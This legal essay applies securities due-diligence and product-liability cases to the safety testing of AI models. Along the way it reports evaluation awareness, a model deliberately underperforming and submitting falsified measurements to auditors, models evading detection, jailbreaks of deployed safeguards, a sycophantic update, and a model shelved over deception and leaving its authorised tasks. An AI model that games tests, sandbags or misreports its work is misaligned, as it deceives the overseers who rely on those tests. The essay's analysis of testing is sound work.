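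In April 2026 Anthropic reported, using a different measure, that Claude Mythos Preview showed awareness in 7.6 per cent of its turns in simulated audits, usually without saying so, and in about 0.3 per cent of turns when the company's staff used it for coding. These figures aren't comparable with the 2025 ones, and coding is less dramatic than most audits. In June Anthropic reported that its measures of awareness in Claude Mythos 5 agreed only weakly with one another, though all of them rose as the test scenarios became more suspicious. The company said equally suspicious situations in real use might also make the model think it was in a test, in which case the tests would be realistic, but it had too few records of such situations to find out.

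A model's awareness that it is being tested matters to a court only if it changes the model's behaviour, and the evidence is mixed. When Anthropic suppressed the internal signs of this awareness in an early version of Mythos Preview, the model cooperated with misuse somewhat more often. A similar experiment on Mythos 5 also increased misbehaviour, but some unrelated changes to the model's internal activity had effects of comparable size. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research in which models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were in a test. But Schoen and Nitishinskaya write in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) that awareness has already influenced the results of alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developer intends.

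Test recognition can greatly weaken a clean result. Suppose a model recognises 58 per cent of the 520 drug prompts as tests and always behaves well when it does. Only the other 218 prompts are informative, so the upper bound rises from 0.57 to about 1.4 per cent. If the model recognises all of them, the clean result sets no bound.

A model could in principle also defeat a test by misbehaving too rarely for the testers to notice. To check whether its models could do this, Anthropic told them to take a certain action 1 per cent of the time. When Mythos 5.1 had neither a source of random numbers nor a procedure for making one, it never took the action in 4,000 attempts at each setting. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 was not meaningfully better at this than earlier models.

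### The deceived examiner

A developer whose model behaved well in testing and badly after release might compare itself to a bank deceived by an issuer. Under Judge Cote's ruling in *WorldCom*, such a bank keeps its defence if it investigated properly. There is some evidence of similar deception by models. In *Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)*, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reports that GPT-5 sometimes submitted falsified measurements to auditors in simulated tasks, and sometimes underperformed on purpose to avoid losing abilities it needed for a goal.

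The comparison applies best to an outside evaluator who had only an ordinary user's access. If she chose realistic tests and reported their limits, a court would have little reason to blame her for behaviour that appeared only after release.

A developer can hardly treat its model's behaviour as a third party's fraud. WorldCom's managers were separate from the banks, and investors could sue them, whereas a model is not a legal person and the developer trained it. The developer can also do what no auditor could, which is examine the model's internal activity and try to suppress signs that it is aware of being tested. And a model may have learned in training to respond differently to prompts that look like tests, without any intent to deceive.

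The developer would also find it hard to claim surprise. Many published reports have made evaluation awareness a known weakness of testing, so a prudent developer would look for it. If the developer's own measurements showed that the model recognised most of the tests, they would be a red flag, because they would make a prudent person doubt the clean result.

Some evaluators have questioned how much tests can show when a model may recognize them or evade detection. According to a post by Ivanov, Apollo Research told Anthropic that it could not properly assess Claude Opus 4.6 because the model was so aware of the tests. In its June review of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) wrote that a much cleaner record in future models could make it more concerned, because they might have learned to evade detection. It thought ruling this out would require deep access to the company's internal systems.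 A developer that released a model after an evaluator had declined to give an opinion would need to show what other evidence it relied on.

### Proof of safety and proof of care

A developer can offer a clean test result to show that releasing the model was reasonable given what the developer knew at the time. The result can't prove that the model was safe, because by the time a family sues, everyone knows that the model has given at least one harmful answer.

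A civil court asks only whether the developer's care was more likely than not reasonable, whichever side has the burden of proof. It doesn't require anyone to prove a failure rate with 95 per cent confidence. That level is a statistical convention, and *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* gives a formula for clean results that works at other confidence levels.

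It would be equally wrong to lower the confidence level from 95 to 50 per cent to match the balance of probabilities used in civil courts. The court applies that standard to whether the developer was careful, while the confidence level concerns how often a test would come out clean at a given failure rate. The change would lower the bound for 520 clean trials to 0.13 per cent, which looks much better for the developer.

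Suppose the developer's expert testifies that 520 clean trials put the failure rate below 0.57 per cent, and the family's expert replies that a model failing once in a thousand questions would pass such a test 59 per cent of the time. Both are right, and the jury still has to decide whether a prudent developer would have stopped at 520. With 2,995 independent prompts, a model with that failure rate would have less than a 5 per cent chance of passing. Whether the developer should have run that many depends on how much work each trial takes. A program might run them overnight, but if each trial needed two hours of a pharmacist's time, 520 might have been enough.

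The developer's own statements about the result also matter. OpenAI wrote in a September 2026 update to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that the absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings. A developer that publishes such a statement can't easily argue later that its clean tests proved the model safe. It can argue more convincingly that it understood its evidence and planned for failures the tests had missed, provided it did plan for them.

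Evaluation awareness may also help a careless developer in a negligence case. If the model would have recognized any test and behaved well in it, the family will struggle to show that more testing would have prevented the death. Section 11, by contrast, does not excuse a defendant for skipping an investigation because it would have been futile.

### How the size of the harm changes the test

A prudent person checks more carefully when a mistake would be worse. Kaur quantifies this as how much worse it would be to release an unsafe model than to delay an acceptable one needlessly. The table shows how many clean, independent trials are needed before release becomes the better choice. Its figures apply when the model is equally likely to be acceptable or unsafe before testing, and an acceptable model fails half as often as an unsafe one.

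| Cost of an unsafe release, relative to a needless delay | Unsafe model fails 1 time in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 |
| 10 times | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
| 100 times | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |

Raising the cost from ten times to a hundred times only doubles the number of trials needed, while a failure that is ten times rarer requires ten times as many. The size of the harm therefore matters mostly because it determines how rare a failure the developer has to worry about.

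Suppose a shop's chatbot gives a customer wrong advice about refunds once in 10,000 questions, and each error costs $50. The expected loss is half a cent per question, which a prudent shop could ignore. Now suppose a medical chatbot gives a dangerous answer about drugs once in 10,000 questions, one in a thousand of those answers leads to a death, and a court values the death at $10 million. The expected loss is $1 per question. The shop can use the first column of the table and stop after a few hundred trials, but the medical developer needs the last column and may have to run more than 90,000.

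Perhaps nobody could write 90,000 independent prompts about drug mixtures, in which case testing can't supply the evidence. The medical developer could still have a pharmacist check answers about doses, limit the chatbot to approved text on dangerous combinations, or stop it from answering questions about drug mixtures. A jury could accept that more testing was impractical and still find the developer careless for releasing the chatbot without any of these precautions.

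## Coverage: whether the model tested is the model released

If a model answers 520 drug prompts without a failure, that is evidence about the model tested. If the developer then retrains it, changes its filters or gives it a memory, patients will be talking to a different product, and the developer needs a reason to think the result still holds. No court appears to have considered this for AI, but *FHFA v. Nomura*, a case about home loans, involved a very similar problem. The bank had checked thousands of loans but still lost its defence, mainly because it tested a different group of loans from the one it sold.

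### The loans behind seven securities

A mortgage-backed security entitles its owner to a share of the payments that a group of homeowners make on their loans. A bank buys the loans from the lenders that made them, places them in a trust and sells the rights to the payments, so the quality of the security depends on the quality of the loans.

Between 2005 and 2007 the investment bank Nomura put together seven of these securities. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies Congress created to support the mortgage market, bought them for about $2 billion. According to the sale documents, the lenders had made all the loans "generally in accordance with" their own rules about who could borrow and how much. After the housing market collapsed, the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA), which by then controlled both buyers, sued Nomura and the bank RBS, an underwriter of four of the seven securities.

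Judge Cote described how Nomura had checked the loans. Nomura bought the 15,806 loans behind the seven securities from lenders, 122 of them individually and the rest as part of 194 batches called pools. It examined nearly every loan in the small pools and in 24 of the 54 large ones. From the other 30 large pools, which supplied 82 per cent of the loans, it examined samples of about 20 to 50 per cent. The traders who bought the loans set the size of each sample, and for 15 of the 30 pools they had agreed with the lender to limit it.

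Outside firms read the sampled files and graded each loan. A loan got a 1 if it met the lender's rules, a 2 if it departed from them in a minor or excusable way, and a 3 if it broke them or important papers were missing. Nomura's policy was to refuse loans graded 3.

| Warning | Figures | What Nomura did |
|---|---|---|
| High rejection rate | 15.2 per cent of the loans checked, against a "typical" 7 to 8 | Never enlarged a sample from the 30 pools |
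| Failing grades from the outside firms | 501 in the large pools | Changed 203 of them to a pass |
| Loans whose final grade was still a 3 | 418 | Put them into the securities |
| Loans whose appraisals looked wrong | 162 | Put them into the securities |
| Audit of 109 loans that the firms had passed | 36 deserved a fail or lacked critical papers | Nothing, on the evidence; four of the seven sales came later |

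The count of 203 overrides comes from FHFA, but Nomura did not offer a different one. Cote found no evidence that Nomura had ever changed a passing grade to a failing one. If its staff had only been correcting the reviewers' mistakes, they would probably have made some corrections in that direction too.

Nomura refused nearly two-thirds of the loans it sampled from one pool, then bought the unsampled 70 per cent of the pool without further checks. In April 2006 the head of its checking group reported that problems with property values in another pool were "off the charts". A trading manager asked whether they should test more. The head of checking thought that was a good idea but warned that the lender might not consider Nomura for future sales. The manager replied that this mattered to them.

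### How the link broke

In December 2014, before the trial, Cote ruled that no reasonable jury could find that either bank had investigated reasonably or taken reasonable care. She found many faults in Nomura's checks, but her main reason, which would have applied even if those checks had been good, was that nobody had checked the groups of loans that made up each security. Nomura tested the pools of loans as it bought them and kept more than two-thirds of the loans for at least two months. Its traders then picked loans from the pools for each security based on credit scores, region and what they thought buyers wanted. An accounting firm confirmed that the totals in the sale documents matched the lenders' spreadsheets, but did not check whether the spreadsheets were right.

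Nomura argued that it had examined nearly 40 per cent of the loans before buying them and could reasonably trust the rest. Cote conceded that this had some intuitive appeal. The argument is flawed because the loans later chosen for a security may be worse than those left out. Suppose a bank buys 1,000 loans, checks 300 and removes the bad ones. Of the 700 unchecked loans, 70 are bad. Traders then choose 350 of the 700 for a security because those loans pay high interest. If bad loans also tend to pay high interest, all 70 could end up in the security, raising the share of bad loans from one in ten to one in five. Checking the original sample could not have revealed this, because the traders had not yet chosen.

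Cote thought it conceivable that the earlier checks, made at purchase, could satisfy a jury. Nomura could have designed them with the later selection in mind, or drawn a fresh sample from each new group. But there was no evidence that anyone at the bank had even asked whether the earlier results still applied.

### Why the riskiest loans were a poor sample

Nomura filled its samples with the loans that looked most likely to cause trouble. A credit-rating agency's computer program picked about 90 per cent of them, and Nomura's staff picked the rest. This may well be a better way to find bad loans than choosing at random, but Nomura could learn little from it about the loans it left out. Cote observed that after examining the 100 loans that looked worst, Nomura could not know whether the next 100 were nearly as bad.

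Suppose a bank checks the 200 riskiest-looking loans in a pool of 1,000 and refuses 40 of them. If the ranking is any good, bad loans are rarer among the other 800, but the rate there could still be 1 per cent (8 loans) or 19 per cent (152 loans). The bank could narrow this down by checking 100 of the 800 at random. If all 100 were sound, the 3/n rule would put the rate below about 3 per cent, or 24 loans. If 15 were bad, the bank would know it had to keep looking.

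Nomura's ranking may not have been much use for this purpose anyway. The program predicted which borrowers would stop paying, but the claim in the sale documents was about whether lenders had followed their own rules. A borrower with an excellent credit score could still have lied about her income. An employee at RBS noticed a similar weakness in that bank's samples and told a colleague that loans to people with low credit scores "are not where we find all the fraud".

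A red team that tries only the most dangerous requests has the same difficulty, and it may also overstate the model's safety. Developers work hardest on the harms they fear most, so a model may be safest where the testers look. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, reported that getting past one model's safeguards took about five hours for a narrow category of biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harmful categories. A developer that attacks its model only with questions about biological weapons may therefore make it look far safer than it is on questions about drugs, whereas Nomura could at least hope that its samples overstated the share of bad loans.

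### The underwriter's own checks

For two of its four securities, RBS read no loan files and relied on Nomura's results. Before one set of results went to RBS, the new head of Nomura's checking group asked the outside reviewer to change 19 failing grades to passing. RBS later asked his group two questions on a conference call, and he told a colleague that he "took the liberty to bullshit them".

Cote held that an underwriter relying on somebody else's review must make sure that the review was thorough, unbiased and reliable, and that it still supports the sale documents on the day they take effect. A hospital choosing a chatbot is not an underwriter, but it would benefit from applying the last condition, because test results from January may not describe the model that patients use in June. A prudent hospital would ask which version the testers attacked and what the developer has changed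 since.

RBS also lost on the other two securities, even though it drew its samples from the right loans, after Nomura had grouped them for sale. An RBS manager twice called one group of loans "crap" and asked to examine a quarter of it, or 1,284 loans. A colleague reminded him that RBS did not own the loans, and RBS examined only 308. For the other security, the manager asked for 250 files and accepted the 102 that Nomura could supply. Outside reviewers failed 33 of these, and RBS overrode 30 of the failing grades in about an hour. RBS also ordered new appraisals of some houses. In each group, about 15 per cent of the appraisals were more than 20 per cent below the lender's figure, and RBS did nothing about it.

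Cote thought it was a close question whether a jury could accept the overrides, but she did not need to answer it because the small samples and the ignored appraisals were enough. She also noted that RBS seemed never to have considered whether the worst loans were among the missing files. Red teams also lose data when a test crashes or runs out of time. If long conversations crash the testing software more often than short ones, the results will omit many of the conversations in which a model is most likely to go wrong.

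### Calculations made for the lawsuit

After FHFA sued, Nomura offered an estimate of how many bad loans it could have expected. The estimate assumed that the unexamined loans in each pool were no worse than the sample, and that the traders' choices had not concentrated the bad ones. On those assumptions, 1,698 of the 9,628 loans whose files nobody had read would be defective. Cote added the 418 loans with failing grades and the 162 with doubtful appraisals, for a total of 2,278 of the 15,806 loans, or about one in seven.

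The judge had already excluded the calculation as evidence because the witness who presented it was not an expert and could not defend its assumptions under cross-examination. She used it only to show that Nomura should have been worried even by its own figures. Nomura did not claim that anyone had done this arithmetic before the sales. She described Nomura's account of its checks as an attempt to piece together "the façade of a due diligence program" after the event.

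Cote gave no more weight to later re-examinations. One of Nomura's experts had re-examined 17 of the 418 failing loans and given reasons for accepting some of them. The RBS manager had reviewed six of the loans he overrode and decided that he would have accepted them at the time. The banks also argued that their expert had found few bad loans. Cote answered that if the statements to buyers were true, the banks would win because nobody had misled the buyers, but that would not make their investigation any better.

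Likewise, if a developer never tested the version it released, an expert's test of that version after a death might help establish whether the model caused the death, but it would not show that the developer had taken care before the release.

### The appeal and Rule 193

FHFA dropped its Section 11 claim before trial, so Cote heard the rest of the case without a jury. In May 2015 she ordered the defendants to take the securities back and refund about $806 million. The Second Circuit affirmed the judgment in *Fed. Hous. Fin. Agency v. Nomura Holding Am., Inc* (2017). The defendants in FHFA's fifteen similar cases before Cote had settled for more than $20 billion.

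The appeals court agreed that the traders' way of choosing loans "broke the inferential chain" between the sample and the description. It acknowledged that judges seldom take the question of reasonable care away from the factfinder, and knew of only two other federal decisions that had done so under Section 12. Freddie Mac's own satisfactory rating of Nomura's checks in March 2006 did not change the court's view.

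Only the Section 12(a)(2) claim was left, so the court had to say what reasonable care means. It drew on general negligence law as well as Section 11 cases, and considered the kind of transaction, the defendant's role in it, the warnings the defendant received and how it responded, and industry practice. That makes the decision easier to apply to a chatbot case than one based on Section 11 alone. However, A&O Shearman's *Second Circuit Affirms $800 Million Judgment Under Securities Act* (2017) argues that much of the ruling may be peculiar to mortgage securities and the financial crisis. A law firm that defends banks has reason to read the ruling narrowly, but the point is fair, because few defendants will leave as many damaging emails as Nomura and RBS did.

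Neither court decided whether a sample has to be random. Cote said she did not need to, because the defences failed anyway. The Second Circuit said only that the unrepresentative samples had contributed to unreasonable conduct in this case.

Both courts took some guidance from the SEC's Rule 193, although the SEC adopted it in 2011, years after the sales, and said it did not intend to change the due diligence defence. The rule requires a company that issues asset-backed securities to review the assets. The review must be "designed and effected to provide reasonable assurance" that the prospectus describes them accurately in all material respects. The issuer may examine a sample if it is large enough to be representative, but must look further if the results warrant it. The SEC declined to set a minimum sample size. Related rules require the issuer to disclose the sample's size, how it chose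 the sample and what it found.

Rule 193 does not apply to AI models, but its standard would suit them because the amount of checking it requires depends on what the company tells people. If a developer advertises that its chatbot never gives dangerous advice about drugs, reasonable assurance would require testing the chatbot that customers will get, in every language the developer offers, with more tests wherever the first ones go badly. If the developer says only that the March version gave no harmful answer to 520 prompts in English, it needs little beyond an accurate record of those tests. A hospital reading that narrower claim would also learn that nobody had tested the June version.

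### What can change after the tests

AI models change after testing, unlike Nomura's loans, which the traders only regrouped between the test and the sale. Developers and deployers can also put an unchanged model to uses that the testers never tried.

| Change or gap | Why the old result may not hold | Check that would restore the link |
|---|---|---|
| More training after the tested checkpoint | Training for one purpose can alter behaviour elsewhere | Rerun the automated tests on the final version and repeat some of the expert attacks |
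| New filters or system prompt | Refusals may have depended on the old ones | Test the whole product with the settings users will get |
| Tools or memory | The model can do more, and over a longer time | Test tasks that use them, over several sessions |
| Fine-tuning by a deployer | New examples can weaken refusals, even if they are harmless | The deployer repeats the developer's tests on its own version |
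| An untested language | The sample left those users out | Take a new sample in each language on offer |
| An update after release | The tests describe a model that nobody uses any more | Test each update before it replaces the old version |

A checkpoint is a copy of a model that the developer saves during training. Testers often work on one that is not quite final, because waiting for the final version would delay the release. OpenAI's *Scope of testing*, from its December 2024 report on the o1 model, is a good example of how a developer can handle this. The company had run some tests on a near-final checkpoint and others on the version of 5 December. It listed the later improvements, which concerned formatting and following instructions, and said it had determined that the earlier results still applied. Nobody at Nomura had made such a determination. A court would still want to know OpenAI's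 reasons, and not everyone accepted its conclusion. The blogger thezvi, in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, complained that the published results did not seem to reflect the model OpenAI had released.

More recent reports contain similar steps. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), Apollo Research tested "a representative checkpoint of the final model". OpenAI also treated most results for GPT-5.5 as good evidence about GPT-5.5 Pro, which is the same model using more computing power for each answer, and tested Pro separately where it thought the difference might matter. Twelve days after that card, OpenAI published the *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), which covers a model with nearly the same name but its own set of safeguards. A hospital that asks for "the GPT-5.5 tests" could therefore receive the wrong report.

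The system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's first message, can matter as much as the training. When Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.1 on its own chat website, safety instructions in the system prompt improved how the model handled harmful requests. A deployer that connects to the model directly and writes its own prompt can't assume the same improvement. OpenAI lets outside developers change the rules on when GPT-5.5 must ask the user before taking a risky action on a computer. If a deployer relaxes those rules, tests run under the default rules no longer cover its product.

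Two products can use the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic released one model as Claude Fable 5, with safeguards that block work in high-risk areas such as biology, and as Claude Mythos 5, which lacks the relevant safeguards and is available to a few trusted partners. If testers fail to get dangerous biology out of Fable, they have learned very little about Mythos. Safeguards also change. Anthropic later amended its report on the two models to clarify that certain concerns related to an earlier version of the safeguards. Such a note takes almost no effort to add and lets readers match a finding to a version.

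Memory can change what a model can do. Anthropic had Fable 5 play a card game with and without files for keeping notes between sessions. The notes improved its play three times as much as they improved the play of an earlier model, Opus 4.8. The result concerns skill at a game, not safety, but it suggests that a deployer can't rely on tests of a chatbot without memory after switching memory on. A medical chatbot that remembers a patient's earlier questions might give better warnings about her medicines, but it might also carry a mistake about her prescription into every later conversation.

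### Updates and new versions

Updates after release are the most likely source of trouble, because they reach people who already rely on the product. In spring 2025, an OpenAI update made ChatGPT flatter its users and sometimes encourage delusions. The former head of OpenAI's testing for dangerous capabilities writes in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now* that the company did not know about the flattery because it had not run the right tests. Even careful tests of earlier versions could not have revealed what a later update would do.

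That April the company also released GPT-4.1 without a safety report of its own. CyberScoop reports that SplxAI, which sells red teaming, tested the model and found it three times more likely than its predecessor to allow deliberate misuse. SplxAI has an interest in finding problems, but a deployer that relied on the old model's report when switching to the new one would still, like Nomura, have had test results for something other than what it was selling.

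A developer might reply that small updates don't each need a full set of tests. Robert Trager, who studies AI governance at Oxford, told Fortune (2025) that learning from one release to the next works best when a company releases models very often and changes little each time. He doubted that this described OpenAI, since some of its new systems might differ greatly from the old ones. When a developer relies on a test of an earlier version, a court could ask how much the model had changed since then and how the developer knew.

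### GPT-5.5's unverified safeguards

The clearest recent mismatch between a tested model and a released one concerns GPT-5.5's safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks. According to OpenAI, experts at the UK AI Security Institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak, a single method that got the model to produce forbidden material in response to every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then made several changes to the safeguards and sent the institute a new version, but a configuration problem in that version kept the institute from verifying that the final safeguards worked. OpenAI released the model in April 2026.

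The institute's only finding therefore concerns safeguards that OpenAI had since replaced, and it was unfavorable. OpenAI also had evidence from separate campaigns in which outside red-teamers attacked the safeguards. The final configuration blocked all of the serious jailbreaks that those campaigns had found and verified, though this is weaker evidence about how it would handle new attacks.

OpenAI's position is better than Nomura's in two respects. It changed the safeguards to make the model safer, while Nomura's traders were trying to please the market. It also published the gap, so a bank or hospital considering GPT-5.5 could take it into account. But a plaintiff could use the same paragraph to show that OpenAI knew the institute had not confirmed the fix. Her lawyer would ask why the company did not send a corrected version and wait. If the first attack took six hours to develop, trying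 it again would probably have taken less time, and the burden of that precaution looks small beside the possible harm. OpenAI might have a good answer, for example that its own staff had already retried the attack many times, but it would need records to prove it.

### Countable loans and open-ended conversations

A developer's lawyer could argue that *Nomura* has little to do with AI. Each of the bank's 15,806 loans either met the lender's rules or did not, and with enough money the bank could have read every file. Nobody can read every conversation a chatbot might have. The Second Circuit gave this argument some support when it described the facts about the loans as "static and knowable" and distinguished the case from one in which a defendant makes a wrong forecast. A claim about how a model will respond to next year's users is at least partly a forecast.

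This is a good reason not to ask a developer for a sample that represents every possible conversation. The nearest substitute is a sample of real conversations. Before releasing GPT-5.5, OpenAI took recent conversations with an earlier model, GPT-5.4, removed identifying details, and had the new model write the last reply in each. From these replies, it estimated that about 0.056 per cent of GPT-5.5's turns might break OpenAI's rules on harassment if no other safeguards were running. When OpenAI tried the method on GPT-5.4 itself, the estimates sometimes differed considerably from the model's behaviour in real use, and OpenAI calls the method experimental. The method also can't cover questions that people will think to ask only once the new model exists.

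The argument is a much weaker answer to the main fault in *Nomura*, because checking whether the testers attacked the released version requires no forecast. On the day of release, an engineer can compare the model's files, system prompt and filter settings with the ones the testers used. She can compute a short code from each file and record it in the test report. The code will almost certainly change if anyone alters the file. If the codes for the tested and released versions match, that part of the link is secure, whatever users later ask.

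If the tested model and the released model don't match, an AI developer can often fix the problem more cheaply than Nomura could. Somebody had to read each loan file, so a fresh sample from every security would have been expensive. A program can put the same 520 drug prompts to the final version, so a developer that skips this can't easily argue that retesting was too burdensome. Expert attacks, however, have to be repeated by people. If a specialist spent three weeks on a checkpoint and the developer then changed only the way the model formats its answers, a prudent developer might ask her to come back for a day to retry her best attacks and look for new ones. If the developer had retrained the model on medical conversations in the meantime, a day would probably not be enough.

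## Failures found in testing and the duty to respond

If a retest turns up new failures, the developer has to decide how to respond. In securities law, a red flag is information that would make a prudent person doubt a statement and look further. An underwriter who sees one in audited accounts can no longer simply rely on the auditor. She already had to investigate the rest of the registration statement, and a red flag there means she must investigate further.

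A defendant gains little by avoiding red flags. In *WorldCom*, the investors pointed to an internal budget from March 2001 that projected first-quarter line costs of $4.65 billion. A month later, the company reported about $4.1 billion. Judge Cote noted their argument that reviewing such documents would have exposed the discrepancy. Similarly, a hospital that never received a developer's failed test result has not seen a red flag, but it may have to explain why it didn't ask for the result.

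### The backdated contract

Judge Hall's opinion in *In re Software Toolworks Inc. Securities Litigation* (1994) gives a good example of underwriters who found a red flag and dealt with it. Toolworks, which made software for personal computers and Nintendo consoles, sold more than $71 million of shares in July 1990 at $18.50 each. By mid-October, each was worth $2.375. Investors sued the two underwriters and the auditor, Deloitte.

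Toolworks had recorded $1.7 million of revenue from a contract with Hyosung, a Korean manufacturer. While investigating, the underwriters found a memorandum in which Hyosung told Toolworks that it had backdated the agreement so that Toolworks could count the revenue in its 1990 financial year. The investors argued that after reading the memorandum, the underwriters could no longer trust Deloitte, which had approved the entry.

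Hall thought the investors might have been right if the underwriters had stopped there. The underwriters confronted Deloitte, which explained that the two companies had made the contract in March and put it in writing in April. The underwriters then insisted that Deloitte reconfirm in writing this contract and Toolworks' other contracts with manufacturers, and asked other accounting firms about Deloitte's method of counting the revenue. The appeals court ruled for the underwriters on this point without a trial.

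Deloitte's accounting may still have been wrong, and the court conceded that there was a genuine dispute over whether the prospectus had treated these contracts properly. The underwriters won because of how they had responded, not because the accounts were shown to be correct. The reliance defence also helped them, since it covered these figures, which were in audited accounts. A developer whose own engineers explain away a failed test does not have that advantage.

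Some red flags take much less work to resolve. Walmart sent the underwriters a memorandum describing an unlimited right to return undamaged games, which contradicted the prospectus. The underwriters called Walmart and learned that the memorandum was mistaken, and the contract confirmed this. The call was enough because Walmart was in a position to know.

The underwriters failed to win without a trial on two other matters. One was a letter of 4 July 1990, in which Toolworks told the SEC that it expected revenue of $21 million to $22 million for the June quarter but had no preliminary figures, when in fact it had some. The underwriters denied helping to draft the letter, but a lawyer who worked on the offering testified that everyone had been involved.

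The other matter was the $7 million in late sales, which the underwriters had accepted largely on Toolworks' word. There was evidence that they knew April had been poor and that the company had no orders for June as of June 8, in what was usually the slowest quarter for Nintendo sales. The late June sales then brought in more than the previous two and a half months of Nintendo sales. Hall held only that a jury could find the underwriters careless, and she sent both matters back for trial.

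### The Pinto's crash tests

If a company finds a danger in testing and does nothing, its test records can increase the damages it has to pay. The best-known example is *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co* (Tamura, 1981). In May 1972 a six-month-old Ford Pinto stalled on a California freeway and caught fire when another car hit it from behind. The driver, Lilly Gray, died, and her 13-year-old passenger, Richard Grimshaw, was severely burned. Because Ford was appealing against a jury's verdict, Justice Tamura took the evidence in the light most favourable to the plaintiffs. His account therefore describes what a jury could have found, and Ford disputed parts of it.

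Ford had crash-tested prototypes and two production cars, partly to see whether they would meet a proposed federal limit on fuel leaks at 20 miles per hour. At 21 miles per hour the fuel tank punctured. Ford also tested modified vehicles. One with a rubber bladder in the tank passed at 21 miles per hour, and others with the tank above the rear axle passed at 31.

According to Tamura, the standard of care among the industry's engineers was to redesign and retest a prototype that failed such a test. Ford sold the Pinto without changes that would have cost $15.30 a car and protected the tank in a collision at 34 to 38 miles per hour with a car like the one that hit Gray's. That car was travelling at 28 to 37 miles per hour.

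The test results had reached the executives who approved production. Tamura held that a jury could find malice in their decision to go ahead. A finding of malice allowed the jury to award punitive damages, which punish a defendant instead of compensating a victim. The jury had awarded Grimshaw $125 million in punitive damages, which the trial judge cut to $3.5 million. The appeals court upheld the lower amount.

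Ford objected to the jury instructions on malice because they referred to the "possible results" of its conduct. It argued that this wording would condemn almost any design, since a safer one is nearly always possible. Tamura agreed that the rule should refer to probable injury, but he thought the wording had not misled this jury. The difference between possible and probable injury would matter to an AI developer, because hundreds of ingenious attacks may prove that a harmful answer is possible without showing that an ordinary user is likely to get one. California has also made punitive damages harder to win since *Grimshaw* by requiring clear and convincing evidence of malice.

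*The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991), by the law professor Gary Schwartz, challenges the popular story that Ford calculated in a memorandum that paying for deaths would be cheaper than fixing the Pinto. Schwartz pointed out that Ford wrote the memorandum for federal regulators, using their value for a human life, and that it covered rollover fires in vehicles across the whole industry, not rear-end collisions. Ford wrote it in 1973, after Gray's accident. A press account also wrongly attributed the cut in punitive damages to a negotiation, and the law firm Horvitz & Levy corrected it.

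These criticisms weaken the popular story more than the ruling. Tamura relied on the crash tests and on the testimony of Harley Copp, the former executive in charge of them. He also relied on a different document, an internal report discussed by managers in April 1971, about how much Ford would save by delaying changes to its fuel systems.

### What the Raine family alleges

Adam Raine was 16 when he died by suicide in April 2025, after months of conversations with ChatGPT. Like *Grimshaw*, his parents' suit against OpenAI alleges that the company knew of a danger and released the product anyway. The table lists the main allegations about testing in the *First Amended Complaint* by the family's lawyers, Edelson PC. These are not court findings.

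| Allegation about GPT-4o | Support the complaint offers | What the family would still have to prove |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI cut months of planned safety tests to one week, to launch a day before a Google event | Press reports, and an employee's remark that the company planned the launch party before knowing if the model was safe | What the testers left out, and whether it would have revealed this danger |
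| Chief executive Sam Altman overruled staff who wanted more time for red teaming | No named source | Who asked, and for which tests |
| OpenAI tested the model almost entirely with single prompts | A later report by OpenAI, in which GPT-4o scored 100 per cent on self-harm instructions with single prompts and 73.5 per cent in longer conversations | Whether OpenAI also tested longer conversations before the launch |
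| OpenAI knew that its safeguards weaken in long conversations | An OpenAI post that says so | When OpenAI learned this |
| Conversations about mental-health crises rose sharply after OpenAI loosened its rules in May 2024 | "Information and belief", meaning that the lawyers expect the evidence to show it | OpenAI's internal data |

The 73.5 per cent score and the post about long conversations both appeared in August 2025, four months after Adam's death. If OpenAI had measured that score before the launch, it would be a warning much like the punctured fuel tank. If OpenAI first measured it in 2025, the score does not show what the company knew, and the family would have to argue that a prudent developer would have measured it sooner. That argument is plausible because the complaint also alleges that OpenAI designed the model to encourage long conversations.

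TIME (2025) reported that the family's amended complaint alleges intentional misconduct, where the original alleged reckless indifference. The change could raise the damages, but the family's lawyers will now have to prove that OpenAI was aware of the risks and disregarded them.

OpenAI declined to comment on the details of the amended complaint but said it continually refines its systems, according to eWeek's *Lawsuit Alleges OpenAI Relaxed ChatGPT Guardrails Before Teen's Death*. In a November 2025 court filing reported by NBC News, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused the death. It argued that Adam had misused the product in breach of its terms, and that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on whether the allegations about testing are true.

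Other plaintiffs have made similar claims. *November 2025 Tech Litigation Roundup* (Batt and Dinçer, 2025) counted seven new product liability suits against OpenAI that month. Tech Justice Law Project's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) and its *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) repeat the allegation about the single week of testing and quote the same remark about the launch party. The repetition adds no evidence because all three complaints rely on the same employee.

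In October 2026 the attorneys general of eight states sued OpenAI, as Bernard and Hendrix (2026) describe in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. They mainly claim that the company called its products safe when they were not, and they accuse it of rushing releases with too little testing. Iowa added a separate claim about how OpenAI tested its autonomous agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. A developer may therefore have to defend its tests against claims that they were dangerous, as well as offer them as proof of care. None of these suits appears to have produced a ruling on test results yet.

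### A release that OpenAI called off

A failed test can also stop a release. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the problems included deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

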